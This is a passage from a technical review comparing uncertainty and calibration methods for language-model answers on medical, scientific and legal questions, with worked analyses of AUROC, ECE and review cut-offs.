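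The researchers compared semantic entropy, two linear probes and the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. One probe learned to predict whether the answer would be right, and the other whether semantic entropy would be high. Each set had 700 questions for training and 150 for testing. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

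| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Probe for right answers | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| *Answers that were right* | 61% | 44% | 21% |

Semantic entropy had the highest average on all three sets, so it ranked first on both general and medical questions. But its lead over perplexity shrank from 0.18 on TriviaQA to 0.08 on MedicalQA.

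The ranking of methods also varied between models. On MedicalQA, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC for Ministral 8B (0.77, compared with 0.57 for the next method), but the probe for right answers did better than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The probe also beat semantic entropy for Qwen on TriviaQA, where many of Qwen's wrong answers had an entropy of zero. With 150 test questions, each AUROC could be off by about 0.1, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

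The lower AUROCs on MedicalQA may not be due to the subject matter. The models were right only a third as often as on TriviaQA, and grading errors lower AUROC more when few answers are right. If the judge misgraded 5% of the TriviaQA answers and 10% of the MedicalQA answers at random, an uncertainty score that worked equally well on both would have an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA but about 0.75 on MedicalQA. That difference is more than half of the drop for semantic entropy. Nobody has measured the judge's actual error rate on these two sets.

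Whether errors seem harder to detect in biomedicine also depends on which general questions are used for comparison. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares six trained detectors on three models. In all 18 combinations, the AUROC on BioASQ was lower than on TriviaQA but higher than on SQuAD (questions about encyclopedia passages) and Natural Questions (questions from web searches). Biomedical errors would therefore seem harder to detect if TriviaQA were the only general set, and easier if Natural Questions were. The best detector on SQuAD and Natural Questions was also the best on BioASQ for two of the models, and the second best for the third.

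Other comparisons across subjects are harder to interpret. *HalluScan* reports a higher average AUROC on scientific questions (0.60) than on web searches (0.55), but its models got 93% of the scientific questions wrong. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests 22 detectors on six collections, including medical and legal ones, and checks whether a program given only the prompt's wording does as well. Trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the HaluBench collection, but all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. When results vary this much between collections, a difference in how researchers built the collections can easily look like a difference between subjects.

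Rankings can also change within medicine, as they did between dialogues and exam questions in the study by Ren and colleagues. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that the methods that rank highest on general questions rank lower on expert ones.

### Ten open models on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto ran the broadest medical comparison, with 1,810 questions. They took 145 questions from each of six common specialties in MedQA and MedMCQA, and 940 from MedExQA, which covers five less common fields such as occupational therapy. They compared average token probability, G-NLL, a confidence rating requested in a second message, and semantic entropy. (An appendix says that they left stated confidence out, but the main chart includes it.)

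To compute semantic entropy, the researchers had each model answer ten times at a temperature of 0.6, with the options in a new order each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen.

Semantic entropy gave the best overall combination of discrimination and calibration. The two token scores did poorly on both with most models, and stated confidence tended to work better in larger models. The paper shows this comparison only as a chart, but it gives exact figures for semantic entropy in a repeat of the test at a temperature of 1:

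| Model | Right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77% | 0.86 | 0.036 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 70% | 0.86 | 0.093 |
| s1.1-32B | 84% | 0.85 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.048 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (medical) | 67% | 0.78 | 0.030 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60% | 0.71 | 0.040 |
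| Mistral-7B | 47% | 0.67 | 0.078 |

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC at the original temperature, significantly above that of s1.1-32B (p = .03), but was third at a temperature of 1. DeepSeek-R1-70B changed more, from being the best-calibrated model in about half of the specialties at 0.6 to having the highest ECE of all ten models at 1. Testoni and Calixto say that temperature had little effect on the overall ranking, which is true of most models but not of these two.

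The 3B model got more than half of the questions wrong in the repeat test, so a high AUROC doesn't make it a good choice. Even with a perfect ranking, a physician would have over a thousand answers to correct.

Shuffling the options may partly explain why such a weak model did so well. Suppose a model picks option A whenever it guesses. With the options in a fixed order, ten samples would all give the same answer, for an entropy of 0. With shuffled options, the samples might split 3, 3, 2 and 2 across the four answers, for an entropy of 1.37, which is close to the maximum. Shuffling would expose guesses that ordinary sampling misses. Testoni and Calixto did not test how much shuffling changed the AUROC.

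### Why G-NLL did poorly

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, proposed G-NLL as a cheap alternative to sampling. Their argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a forecast against what actually happened. Under the logarithmic rule, a model's uncertainty about its output is the entropy of all the answers it could give, and estimating that takes many samples. Under the zero-one rule, which counts only whether the output was the most probable one, the uncertainty is simply

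1 − P(most probable answer)

Finding the most probable answer would mean searching an enormous number of possible texts, so G-NLL uses the answer produced by taking the most probable token at each step.

Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matched or beat established methods on general tasks. They advise against dividing the score by the number of tokens because that makes the approximation worse.

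G-NLL ranks questions exactly as sequence likelihood does when both are computed on the same answers, so Vashurin and colleagues had in effect already tested it on general questions. They found that it worked well on short answers and much less well on long ones. In Testoni and Calixto's study, G-NLL covered the model's whole explanation, so a low value could reflect a short or predictable explanation rather than a reliable choice.

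Results for single-letter answers also suggest that the format was the cause. When an answer is one token long, G-NLL is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. The letter probabilities that Bentegeac and colleagues measured on American medical exam questions were therefore equivalent to G-NLL. Their AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.87, which shows that G-NLL can work on medical questions. None of these studies tested the effect of format directly by comparing long general answers with equally long medical ones from the same model.

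### Medical fine-tuning

Extra medical training did not consistently improve uncertainty scores. At a temperature of 1, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B and had a lower ECE, but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.78 against 0.81). OpenBioLLM-70B did worse than Llama-3.1-70B on all three measures, and its ECE was more than twice as high.

OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate of the ten models on questions about procedures and operations, answering 72% correctly, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination on those questions. Testoni and Calixto suggest that training on medical text makes models overconfident.

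These comparisons can't isolate the effect of medical training because the two medical models build on Llama 3, while the general models are from the later Llama 3.1 release. Comparing each medical model with the exact model it came from would be more informative.

### Specialties and question types

No model had the best uncertainty scores in every specialty. In paediatrics, for example, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right more often than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%), but Llama was better calibrated. Boie and colleagues also found that calibration varied by specialty. With 145 questions per common specialty, some of this variation must be due to chance.

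Testoni and Calixto's results for three OpenAI models give an idea of how much. The table shows AUROCs for semantic entropy.

| Specialty | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Cardiology | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Occupational therapy | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Paediatrics | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Biomedical engineering | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
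| Infectious diseases | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Neurology | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gastroenterology | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy worked well in clinical psychology and paediatrics with all three models, so those results probably reflect something about the questions. Its AUROC in cardiology was high only with GPT-4.1, which got about 15 cardiology questions wrong, so few that the AUROC could be off by about 0.1. Among the ten specialties in the table, clinical laboratory science was the worst for GPT-4.1 but the third best for the other two models. The GPT-4.1 results alone therefore give a hospital little reason to trust semantic entropy in cardiology or distrust it in clinical laboratory science.

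The paper also describes these OpenAI models as well calibrated, but some of the figures supporting that claim cannot be right. In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 was right 31% of the time, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.50, so they did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score should therefore be roughly 0.2. The paper reports 0.016 for the average of ECE and Brier score, which would require a Brier score of 0.032 or less.

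For the other breakdown, Llama-3.1-70B sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure or operation, and other. Its labels matched a researcher's on 94 of 100 questions. Definitions were among the easiest for most models, and procedures were hard for all of them. Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types.

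That pattern may come partly from the speech-language pathology questions, whose answer key may be faulty. s1.1-32B was right on about 87% of the questions in the other ten specialties but on no more than 85% of any question type, so the results by type must include the speech-language pathology questions. DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B were right on only 62–63% of procedure questions, although both scored above 80% in every specialty except speech-language pathology. If many of the procedure questions come from that field, a faulty key would make procedures look hard and the models' confidence look uninformative. Repeating the analysis without the 130 speech-language pathology questions would show how much they contribute to the pattern.

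### Counting "Wait"

Testoni and Calixto also built a score from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B write out. They counted its tokens, the questions the model asks itself and the number of times it writes "Wait", which often comes just before the model reconsiders a step. A linear formula turns the three normalized counts into a confidence score:

confidence = b + w_1 · length + w_2 · questions + w_3 · waits

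The researchers fitted the constant b and the three weights separately for each model:

| | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning length | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Self-posed questions | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| "Wait" | −0.08 | +0.07 |

Longer reasoning lowers the confidence score for both models. At a given length, more uses of "Wait" lower it for DeepSeek but raise it for s1.1. One model's formula would therefore fit the other poorly, and "Wait" is not a dependable sign of doubt.

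The fitted score beat both token scores and came close to semantic entropy, using one answer per question instead of ten. But it was fitted using answers labelled right or wrong for 40% of the questions, while semantic entropy used no labels. A plain sum of the three counts, which also needs no labels, beat the token scores in most cases, mainly on AUROC. In the less common specialties, the fitted score worked well for DeepSeek but brought little improvement for s1.1. A hospital could use this method only with models that show their reasoning.

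### Why studies disagree about sampling

Wu and colleagues found that sampling methods performed close to chance in their Llama 2 benchmark, while Savage and colleagues and Testoni and Calixto found them the best available. These results conflict less than they appear to, because in the study by Savage and colleagues, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.56 for Llama 2 70B on treatment questions. Their higher figures for diagnosis may partly reflect the mix of easy and hard cases.

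Part of the difference comes from weak models, especially on multiple-choice questions. The 7B model in the Llama 2 benchmark got 30% of the MedQA questions right. If it could answer some questions and guessed the rest at random among four options, it could answer about 7% and guessed another 23% correctly. Even a score that perfectly separated guesses from the other answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.61, because it could not separate correct guesses from wrong ones.

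Low accuracy hurts uncertainty methods less on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, because few free-text answers are right by luck. In the study by Savage and colleagues, Llama 2 70B got only 14–22% of the open-ended questions right, but agreement still had an AUROC of 0.77 on diagnosis. The small models tested by Phillips and colleagues were right about as rarely on MedicalQA, where semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.70.

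Model strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because another study got better results from the same model. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) reports that semantic entropy with Llama 2 13B Chat had AUROCs of 0.61 on MedQA and 0.66 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.49 and 0.52 in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Some of its results use word-overlap grading, which can favour particular scores, so its figures may be too high. Still, the gap suggests that the procedure also matters.

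The sampling settings probably matter less. Wu and colleagues drew five answers at a temperature of 0.5. In the obstetrics study, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.2 lowered semantic entropy's score by only 0.05, and rankings were similar at 0.6 and 1 for most of Testoni and Calixto's models. The number of answers doesn't seem decisive either, since the baseline methods in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* gained little from more than five.

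A more promising explanation is how each study counted agreement. Testoni and Calixto compared option letters, which is almost free of error, while Savage and colleagues used GPT-4 or embeddings to judge whether answers agreed. When a program groups free-text answers to compute semantic entropy, it may separate two explanations that reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning. The obstetrics study counts against this explanation, because its AUROC was 0.76 even though specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of the questions they checked.

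None of these studies tested which of the differences explains the near-chance results in the Llama 2 benchmark. Running Llama 2 13B through Testoni and Calixto's procedure, with and without shuffled options, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from the sampling and counting method.

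## Results on scientific and legal questions

Many science questions require several steps, such as choosing a formula, substituting values and converting units, and a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on such questions, using open models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Google, all released by August 2025. One experiment measured the probabilities that up to 20 models assigned to answer letters. The other compared four scores on 685,000 long answers from 12 models.

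Of the seven data sets in the paper, only GPQA is at graduate level. SciBench contains college textbook problems in physics, chemistry and maths, while ARC and SciQ contain easier science questions. The rest are MMLU and two sets of school maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Much of the evidence therefore comes from questions that don't require an expert to answer them.

### Token probabilities after instruction tuning

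A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has not yet been instruction-tuned. Müller and colleagues compared base models with tuned models from the same families, using the probabilities they gave to the answer letters A to D on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, even on questions they got wrong, while the base models spread it more widely. Calibration usually got worse after tuning, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in 2023, though a few Mistral models were exceptions.

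Results for base models also depend on whether a study uses raw or rescaled letter probabilities. With the prompt that Müller and colleagues chose, base models gave the four letters only 24% of the probability on average, compared with 99% for tuned models. The rest went to other tokens, because base models often did not recognize that the prompt called for a letter. A low raw probability mostly reflected this failure, although the researchers had expected it to indicate general doubt about the question. Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to one improved calibration considerably.

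Models that reason before answering differed by company. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one letter, like other tuned models. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models left more for the other letters and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek and Qwen models consider several options while they reason, and that each company's training methods explain the difference. One DeepSeek model fits this explanation because it is a retrained version of Meta's Llama, and Meta's own tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter.

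The result for Magistral is weaker evidence. The model almost never finished reasoning within the length limit, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to choose a letter. This interruption may have affected its probabilities.

Müller and colleagues also found larger calibration errors on GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K than on MMLU. They conclude that letter probabilities are reliable for questions that test factual recall but not for those that require reasoning. However, if a model is nearly 100% confident in every answer, its ECE is close to its error rate, which rises on harder questions whether or not they require reasoning. They warn later in the paper that ECE depends on accuracy in this way.

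*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the opposite. It compares 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reports better uncertainty estimates on reasoning questions than on questions that mostly test knowledge. Because all the questions come from one collection, the comparison avoids some of the differences between data sets. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning itself makes uncertainty scores worse.

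### Bunched scores can still rank answers

The collapse of letter probabilities toward 100% does not necessarily contradict the medical exam results of Bentegeac and colleagues, who found AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 for letter probabilities in tuned models. Even when the probabilities are all close to 100%, they may still tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It gives its chosen letter a probability of 99.99% when it is right and 99.9% when it is wrong. The ECE is 0.20, because the model is almost 100% confident and only 80% accurate, but the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. A reviewer could find all 20 errors by checking the answers below 99.95%. If every chosen letter had the same probability, close to 100%, the ECE would still be 0.20 but the AUROC would be 0.5.

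Rounding the first model's probabilities to whole percentages would also reduce its AUROC to 0.5, so anyone who uses letter probabilities should keep several decimal places or store the log probabilities (−0.0001 and −0.0010 in this example).

The medical exam results resemble those of the first model. The best cut-offs were between 91% and 100%, so small differences near the top of the scale carried much of the useful information. Müller and colleagues draw their conclusions mainly from calibration plots. These plots group the highest scores into a single bin, so they cannot show whether the order within that bin is useful.

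One of the paper's examples compares two plots of accuracy against confidence. Accuracy clearly rises with confidence in the first, but the second shows no meaningful relationship. The second has a lower ECE, which the paper presents as a warning about that measure. But its AUROC is only slightly lower than the first's, as one would expect if much of the useful ranking lay inside the top confidence bin.

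The researchers argue that rescaling the probabilities cannot repair a collapse, because once one letter is much more probable than the others, the remaining differences are mostly noise. They did not test this. It would be true of a model whose probabilities have an AUROC near 0.5, but not of the models in the medical exam study. A hospital could recalibrate those models' scores using graded answers.

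Newer models' token probabilities may be closer to failing completely at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-6 Sol's did little better than chance on PubMedQA, though somewhat better on DiagnosisArena. Token probabilities are safe to rely on only if their AUROC has been measured for the model and kind of question in use.

### Four scores for long answers

In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues sampled ten full answers with step-by-step reasoning from each model for every prompt. For arithmetic questions, the model gave a number. For multiple-choice questions, it labeled each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, so that the order of the options could not affect the result.

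The researchers then computed four confidence scores:

- **Stated confidence:** the model gives a probability that its answer is correct.
- **P(True):** the model sees its answer again and labels it "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is the confidence.
- **Answer consistency:** the share of the ten answers that agree with the answer being scored.
- **Claim conditional probability:** each token gets a score for how far its likely alternatives would preserve the meaning, and the scores of all the tokens are multiplied together.

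Only answer consistency was well calibrated. Accuracy rose with agreement between answers on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Answers varied more on GPQA and SciBench, where the models made more mistakes.

Stated confidence took only a few values, most of them high, and showed no meaningful relationship with accuracy in models without reasoning. It worked somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench. OpenAI made both gpt-oss and GPT-6 Sol, whose stated confidence was informative on medical questions. OpenAI's training may explain these results, but Müller and colleagues could not check because the company has not published the details.

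Like the letter probabilities, P(True) collapsed. In several models it was close to 100% for nearly every answer. The model judges its answer after writing a long argument for it, and the researchers suggest that this commits it to saying "True".

Claim conditional probability failed mainly because of multiplication. Even if every token has a score of 99.9%, the product shrinks as the answer gets longer:

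| Typical answer | Average length | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model without reasoning, MMLU | 500 tokens | 61% |
| Tuned model without reasoning, GPQA | 1,123 tokens | 33% |
| Reasoning model, GPQA | 4,194 tokens | 1.5% |

The lengths are averages from the study, but the products are illustrative. Real products fall faster because some tokens score much lower. A single mistake by the program that compares meanings can lower the whole product, and unimportant words such as "the" count as much as the key term. Like sequence likelihood, the product tends to be higher for short answers.

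The inventors of claim conditional probability designed it for single claims, so this is not a fair test of their method. Müller and colleagues tried to extract claims from the long answers first, but found this resource-intensive and unreliable.

### How far to trust the result for consistency

Judging each option separately probably made answer consistency look better calibrated than it would be on whole questions. A model that picks the same wrong option out of four every time is still scored as half right, because it correctly rejects the other two wrong options.

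A model that is always consistent and picks the right option on 70% of questions has an ECE of 0.30 when whole questions are scored. When each option is scored separately, the same model has an accuracy of 85% and an ECE of 0.15. This may help explain why the ultrasound study, which scored whole questions, found much worse calibration for the majority share.

Müller and colleagues also scored all ten answers to each prompt, not only the most common one, which makes consistency look better in another way. Suppose the ten judgements on each of 100 options split nine to one, and the majority is right on 80 options. Every majority answer then has a score of 90%, so the score cannot be used to tell which 20 are wrong. Across all 1,000 judgements, however, the AUROC is 0.64 because the lone dissenting judgement is usually wrong, which doesn't help a user who already takes the most common answer.

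The paper presents the AUROCs for these four scores only in a chart. Its other measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the bins of a calibration plot. Each non-empty bin has equal weight, whether it contains three answers or 3,000. This makes the correlation noisy for stated confidence and P(True), whose lower bins are often nearly empty.

The comparison also left out some of the strongest competing methods. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity and average similarity because calibration requires a score between 0 and 1. They also excluded semantic entropy, partly because they regard it as a method for single claims, although the obstetrics study applied it to whole answers. Answer consistency was the best of the four methods tested, but it may not be the best for scientific questions.

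The 685,000 answers also cover only about 2,000 questions per model, 250 from each data set, with the easy and hard parts of ARC counted separately. The grading seems fairly reliable. When three language models graded 10,000 answers to MMLU questions, all three gave the same grade to 97.7% of them. That check did not include GPQA or SciBench, where answers are harder to grade.

### Reasoning or final answer

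Some methods compute a score by comparing the reasoning in a model's sampled answers as well as the conclusions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* tests whether these scores depend on the reasoning. It covers five models and four sets of questions, including GPQA Diamond, and all the scores use the same ten answers to each question.

The first test, FORCE, replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The second, REMOVE, deletes the lines that state the answer. Neither change affects whether the reasoning is sound, so a score based on the reasoning should separate right from wrong responses about as well as before. Several existing scores changed substantially, which suggests they relied on the final answers or on how the responses presented them.

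This is a serious problem for a method meant to check the argument. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a derivation is sound even when its result is correct. It matters less to someone who only wants to find wrong answers, because disagreement among final answers is evidence of error. FORCE removes that evidence by making all ten final answers the same, which would not happen in ordinary use on a question that is difficult for the model.

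The paper also proposes a score called TRACT, which needs only the text of the sampled answers. It combines 11 simple measurements, such as how often the model asks itself a question, whether hedging words become more frequent and how much the vocabulary differs between answers. TRACT passed both tests more often than the other scores, and on unchanged answers it performed about as well as they did or better. Performance on unchanged answers matters too, because a random score also has the same AUROC before and after the changes.

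The meaning of TRACT's measurements depends on writing style. A question in a terse list of steps may signal confusion, while one in a long explanation may only introduce the next point. The score therefore gives little weight to questions and vocabulary when the steps average about 28 words. The count of "Wait" in the clinical study had a similar weakness.

### Questions about American case law

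*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) studied how often GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave false answers about American court decisions. These models are old, so their error rates are not a good guide to those of current models, but the study shows how an uncertainty score can fail on legal questions.

The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. The simplest tasks were to say whether a case exists, which court decided it, where it was published and which judge wrote the opinion. Harder tasks included saying whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, when a later court overruled the case, and whether two cases agree. The researchers took the correct answers from existing legal databases.

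An answer that did not match the database counted as a hallucination, but a refusal to answer did not. On these tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time.

Dahl and colleagues measured confidence with a form of sample consistency rather than by asking the models how confident they were. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, drew ten more at temperature 1, and used the share of those ten that matched the first answer as the confidence.

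The table shows the ECE for questions about Supreme Court cases, with three worked examples in the prompt. The last two rows combine the tasks and all three court levels.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.998 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Where was it published? | 0.191 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
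| Who wrote the opinion? | 0.454 | 0.347 | 0.142 | 0.454 |
| Affirmed or reversed? | 0.239 | 0.314 | 0.165 | 0.283 |
| When was it overruled? | 0.377 | 0.680 | 0.154 | 0.754 |
| Do two cases agree? | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.152 | 0.548 |
| *All tasks and courts* | 0.190 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.421 |
| *All, after rescaling* | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

The paper's own table gives 100 cases per court level, but its standard errors are so small that it must be based on thousands.

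All four models were overconfident. When asked whether two cases agree, GPT-4 was right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.319 implies that roughly 87% of its samples matched its first answer, so a lawyer who checked the answer by asking again would usually have received the same one.

Dahl and colleagues report that calibration was worse on more complex tasks. The table broadly supports this, but GPT-4's highest ECE was for naming the author of an opinion, which they class as a simple task. They attribute errors of this kind to the models naming well-known courts and judges too often. For example, Llama 2 tended to name Justice Story, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean.

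The researchers also say that calibration was worse for lower courts, but their figures do not show a general pattern. Naming the court was the only task on which ECE rose for all four models at lower court levels. That task is trivial for Supreme Court cases, because the citation in the prompt identifies the court. When GPT-4 had to name the author, its ECE fell from 0.454 for the Supreme Court to 0.357 for the courts of appeals and 0.320 for the district courts.

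### What a legal ECE can hide

Llama 2's ECE was 0.998 because, with worked examples in the prompt, it answered "no" to every question in the existence test, where every case was real. Its samples all agreed on the wrong answer, so measuring confidence by agreement gave every error the highest possible confidence.

GPT-3.5 shows the opposite problem. Without worked examples, it wrongly denied the existence of only 0.1% of real district court cases, and its ECE was 0.004. But when Dahl and colleagues asked about invented district court cases, it accepted 97% of them as real. The ECE came from a test of real cases, where "yes" was always correct, so it doesn't measure how well the confidence score would detect invented citations, which is where lawyers most need help.

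PaLM 2 had an ECE of 0.001 when asked where district court cases were published, although 99.9% of its answers were wrong. Its samples must have almost never agreed with its first answer, which correctly indicates that the answer is unreliable, but a confidence score of 0% for every question would have given the same ECE. Results like this help explain why PaLM 2 had the lowest ECE overall even though it made more mistakes than GPT-4.

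Rescaling reduced the overall ECE for every model, but it did not always make the scores more useful. Llama 2's ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.035 because rescaling compressed all its confidence scores to between 0 and 30%. On the task of judging whether two cases agree, the rescaled ECE was at most 0.002 for all four models, although none did much better than guessing. Giving every answer a score of about 50% would produce an ECE that low.

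Some models also accepted false premises. When asked what a justice had argued in a Supreme Court dissent that the justice never wrote, GPT-4 supplied an argument 69% of the time and PaLM 2 did so 99% of the time. Llama 2 never did, but often only because it denied that the case or the justice existed. Dahl and colleagues did not measure confidence on these questions, so their results don't show whether agreement would have revealed the invented arguments.

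### Contradictions as evidence of error

Some legal questions have no ready-made answers to check a model against. For these, Dahl and colleagues used contradictions to estimate how often models misstated the central holding of a case (the legal principle it established) and four other complex facts. They drew two answers from a model at a temperature of 1 and asked GPT-4 whether the answers contradicted each other. GPT-4's judgments agreed with those of two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. When GPT-4 was the model being tested, its answers about the central holdings of Supreme Court cases contradicted each other 60% of the time.

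When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong but the other may be right, so the hallucination rate must be at least half the contradiction rate. The paper instead treats the full contradiction rate as the minimum. If a model is right 90% of the time and each wrong answer contradicts the right one, about 18% of pairs will contain a contradiction, although only 10% of answers are wrong. GPT-4 therefore misstated at least 30% of those holdings, not at least 60%. The true figure could be much higher, because the method misses any error that appears in both answers.

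For a law firm, this means that a contradiction is a good reason to check both answers but does not show which one is wrong. The calibration results are unaffected because they come only from questions with an answer key.

### What the legal evidence can support

Dahl and colleagues tested only one uncertainty score, agreement among samples, and found it overconfident on these tasks in 2023 models. They did not compare it with stated confidence, token probabilities or semantic entropy, and they reported no AUROC, so their results don't show how well agreement ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The study covers only American federal cases, and lawyers elsewhere may rely more on statutes or on courts that appear less often in training text.

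The medical comparisons are not enough to determine which method is best for law. Most of them use exam questions with one correct answer, whereas the right answer to a legal question can depend on the jurisdiction and the date. Models also tend to invent court cases, an error with no close equivalent in a multiple-choice exam, which supplies every option.

Legal research tools that search a database before answering may avoid many invented citations. Dahl and colleagues point out, however, that such a tool must also detect when a later court has overruled a case or when courts in different regions disagree. If the search returns an overruled case, ten answers based on it may all agree and pass an automated check against the retrieved text. A useful legal score would also have to account for whether the source is still good law in the relevant court.

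## Using uncertainty scores to decide which answers need review

A hospital can decide which answers need review by setting a cut-off for the uncertainty score. Answers with uncertainty below the cut-off pass without review, and a physician checks the rest. The cut-off determines how many wrong answers go unreviewed and how many correct answers physicians check unnecessarily.

### One cut-off applied to 2,522 answers

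The exam comparison by Bentegeac and colleagues shows what such a rule would do. GPT-4o got 89% of 2,522 questions right. With the best cut-off on its letter probabilities, 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones would pass:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without review | 1,773 | 36 | 1,809 |
| Go to a physician | 472 | 241 | 713 |
| All answers | 2,245 | 277 | 2,522 |

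One in three answers sent to the physician is wrong. In 713 answers picked at random, the physician would find only about 78 errors. If the physician corrects every error in the review pile, the share of all answers that are wrong falls from 11% to 1.4%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful the errors are. Suppose a missed error costs as much as k reviews. The total cost of the rule, measured in reviews, is then

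713 + 36k

Checking every answer costs the equivalent of 2,522 reviews, and checking none costs 277 × k, where k is the cost of one missed error, measured in reviews. The rule is cheaper than both only when k is between about 3 and 50. If a missed error costs as much as 100 reviews, the hospital should check every answer or choose a stricter cut-off.

The formula for this cut-off gives equal weight to the two pass rates, 79% and 13%. Because there are about eight right answers for every wrong one, a missed error counts as much as roughly eight unnecessary reviews. That may be reasonable for a question about terminology, but not for one about a drug dose.

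When confidence is well calibrated, a hospital can set the cut-off directly from the harm. An answer with probability p of being right needs review if

(1 − p) · k > 1, or p < 1 − 1/k

The confidence cut-off is 87.5% if missing an error is as bad as doing eight reviews, and 99% if it is as bad as doing 100. Boie and colleagues also conclude that no single threshold suits every use. Raising the threshold reduces confident errors but withholds more correct answers, though they mistakenly write that "lowering the confidence threshold" does this.

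### When errors are rarer

The same cut-off produces a very different workload when the model's accuracy changes. The next table holds the rates at 79% and 13% and varies only the accuracy, though in practice those rates would probably change too.

| Accuracy | Pass | Errors that pass | Go to review | Errors in review | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,327 | 131 | 1,195 | 878 | 1.4 |
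| 89% | 1,809 | 36 | 713 | 241 | 3.0 |
| 98% | 1,959 | 7 | 563 | 44 | 12.8 |

At 98% accuracy, the physician reads almost 13 answers to find one error. The score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but there are fewer errors to find. Reviewers who see mostly correct answers may also become less attentive and miss more errors.

### Why a cut-off looks better on the data used to choose it

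Bentegeac and colleagues appear to have tried every possible cut-off on one set of questions and kept the best. This favours a cut-off that happens to suit those questions, and some of that advantage will not carry over to new ones. The effect is probably small with 2,522 questions but could be large with 50.

Chance also affects the number of missed errors. GPT-4o's 13%, or 36 missed errors, has a 95% confidence interval of 8.8% to 17%, or 24 to 47 missed errors. In the rheumatology study described earlier, all 23 answers with a stated probability of at least 90% were right, but the true error rate among such answers could be as high as 12%.

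A hospital should choose a cut-off on one set of graded cases and test it on another. If it checks 300 answers that pass the cut-off and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among such answers is below 1%. This holds only for similar cases and the same version of the model.

### Recalibrating scores on local cases

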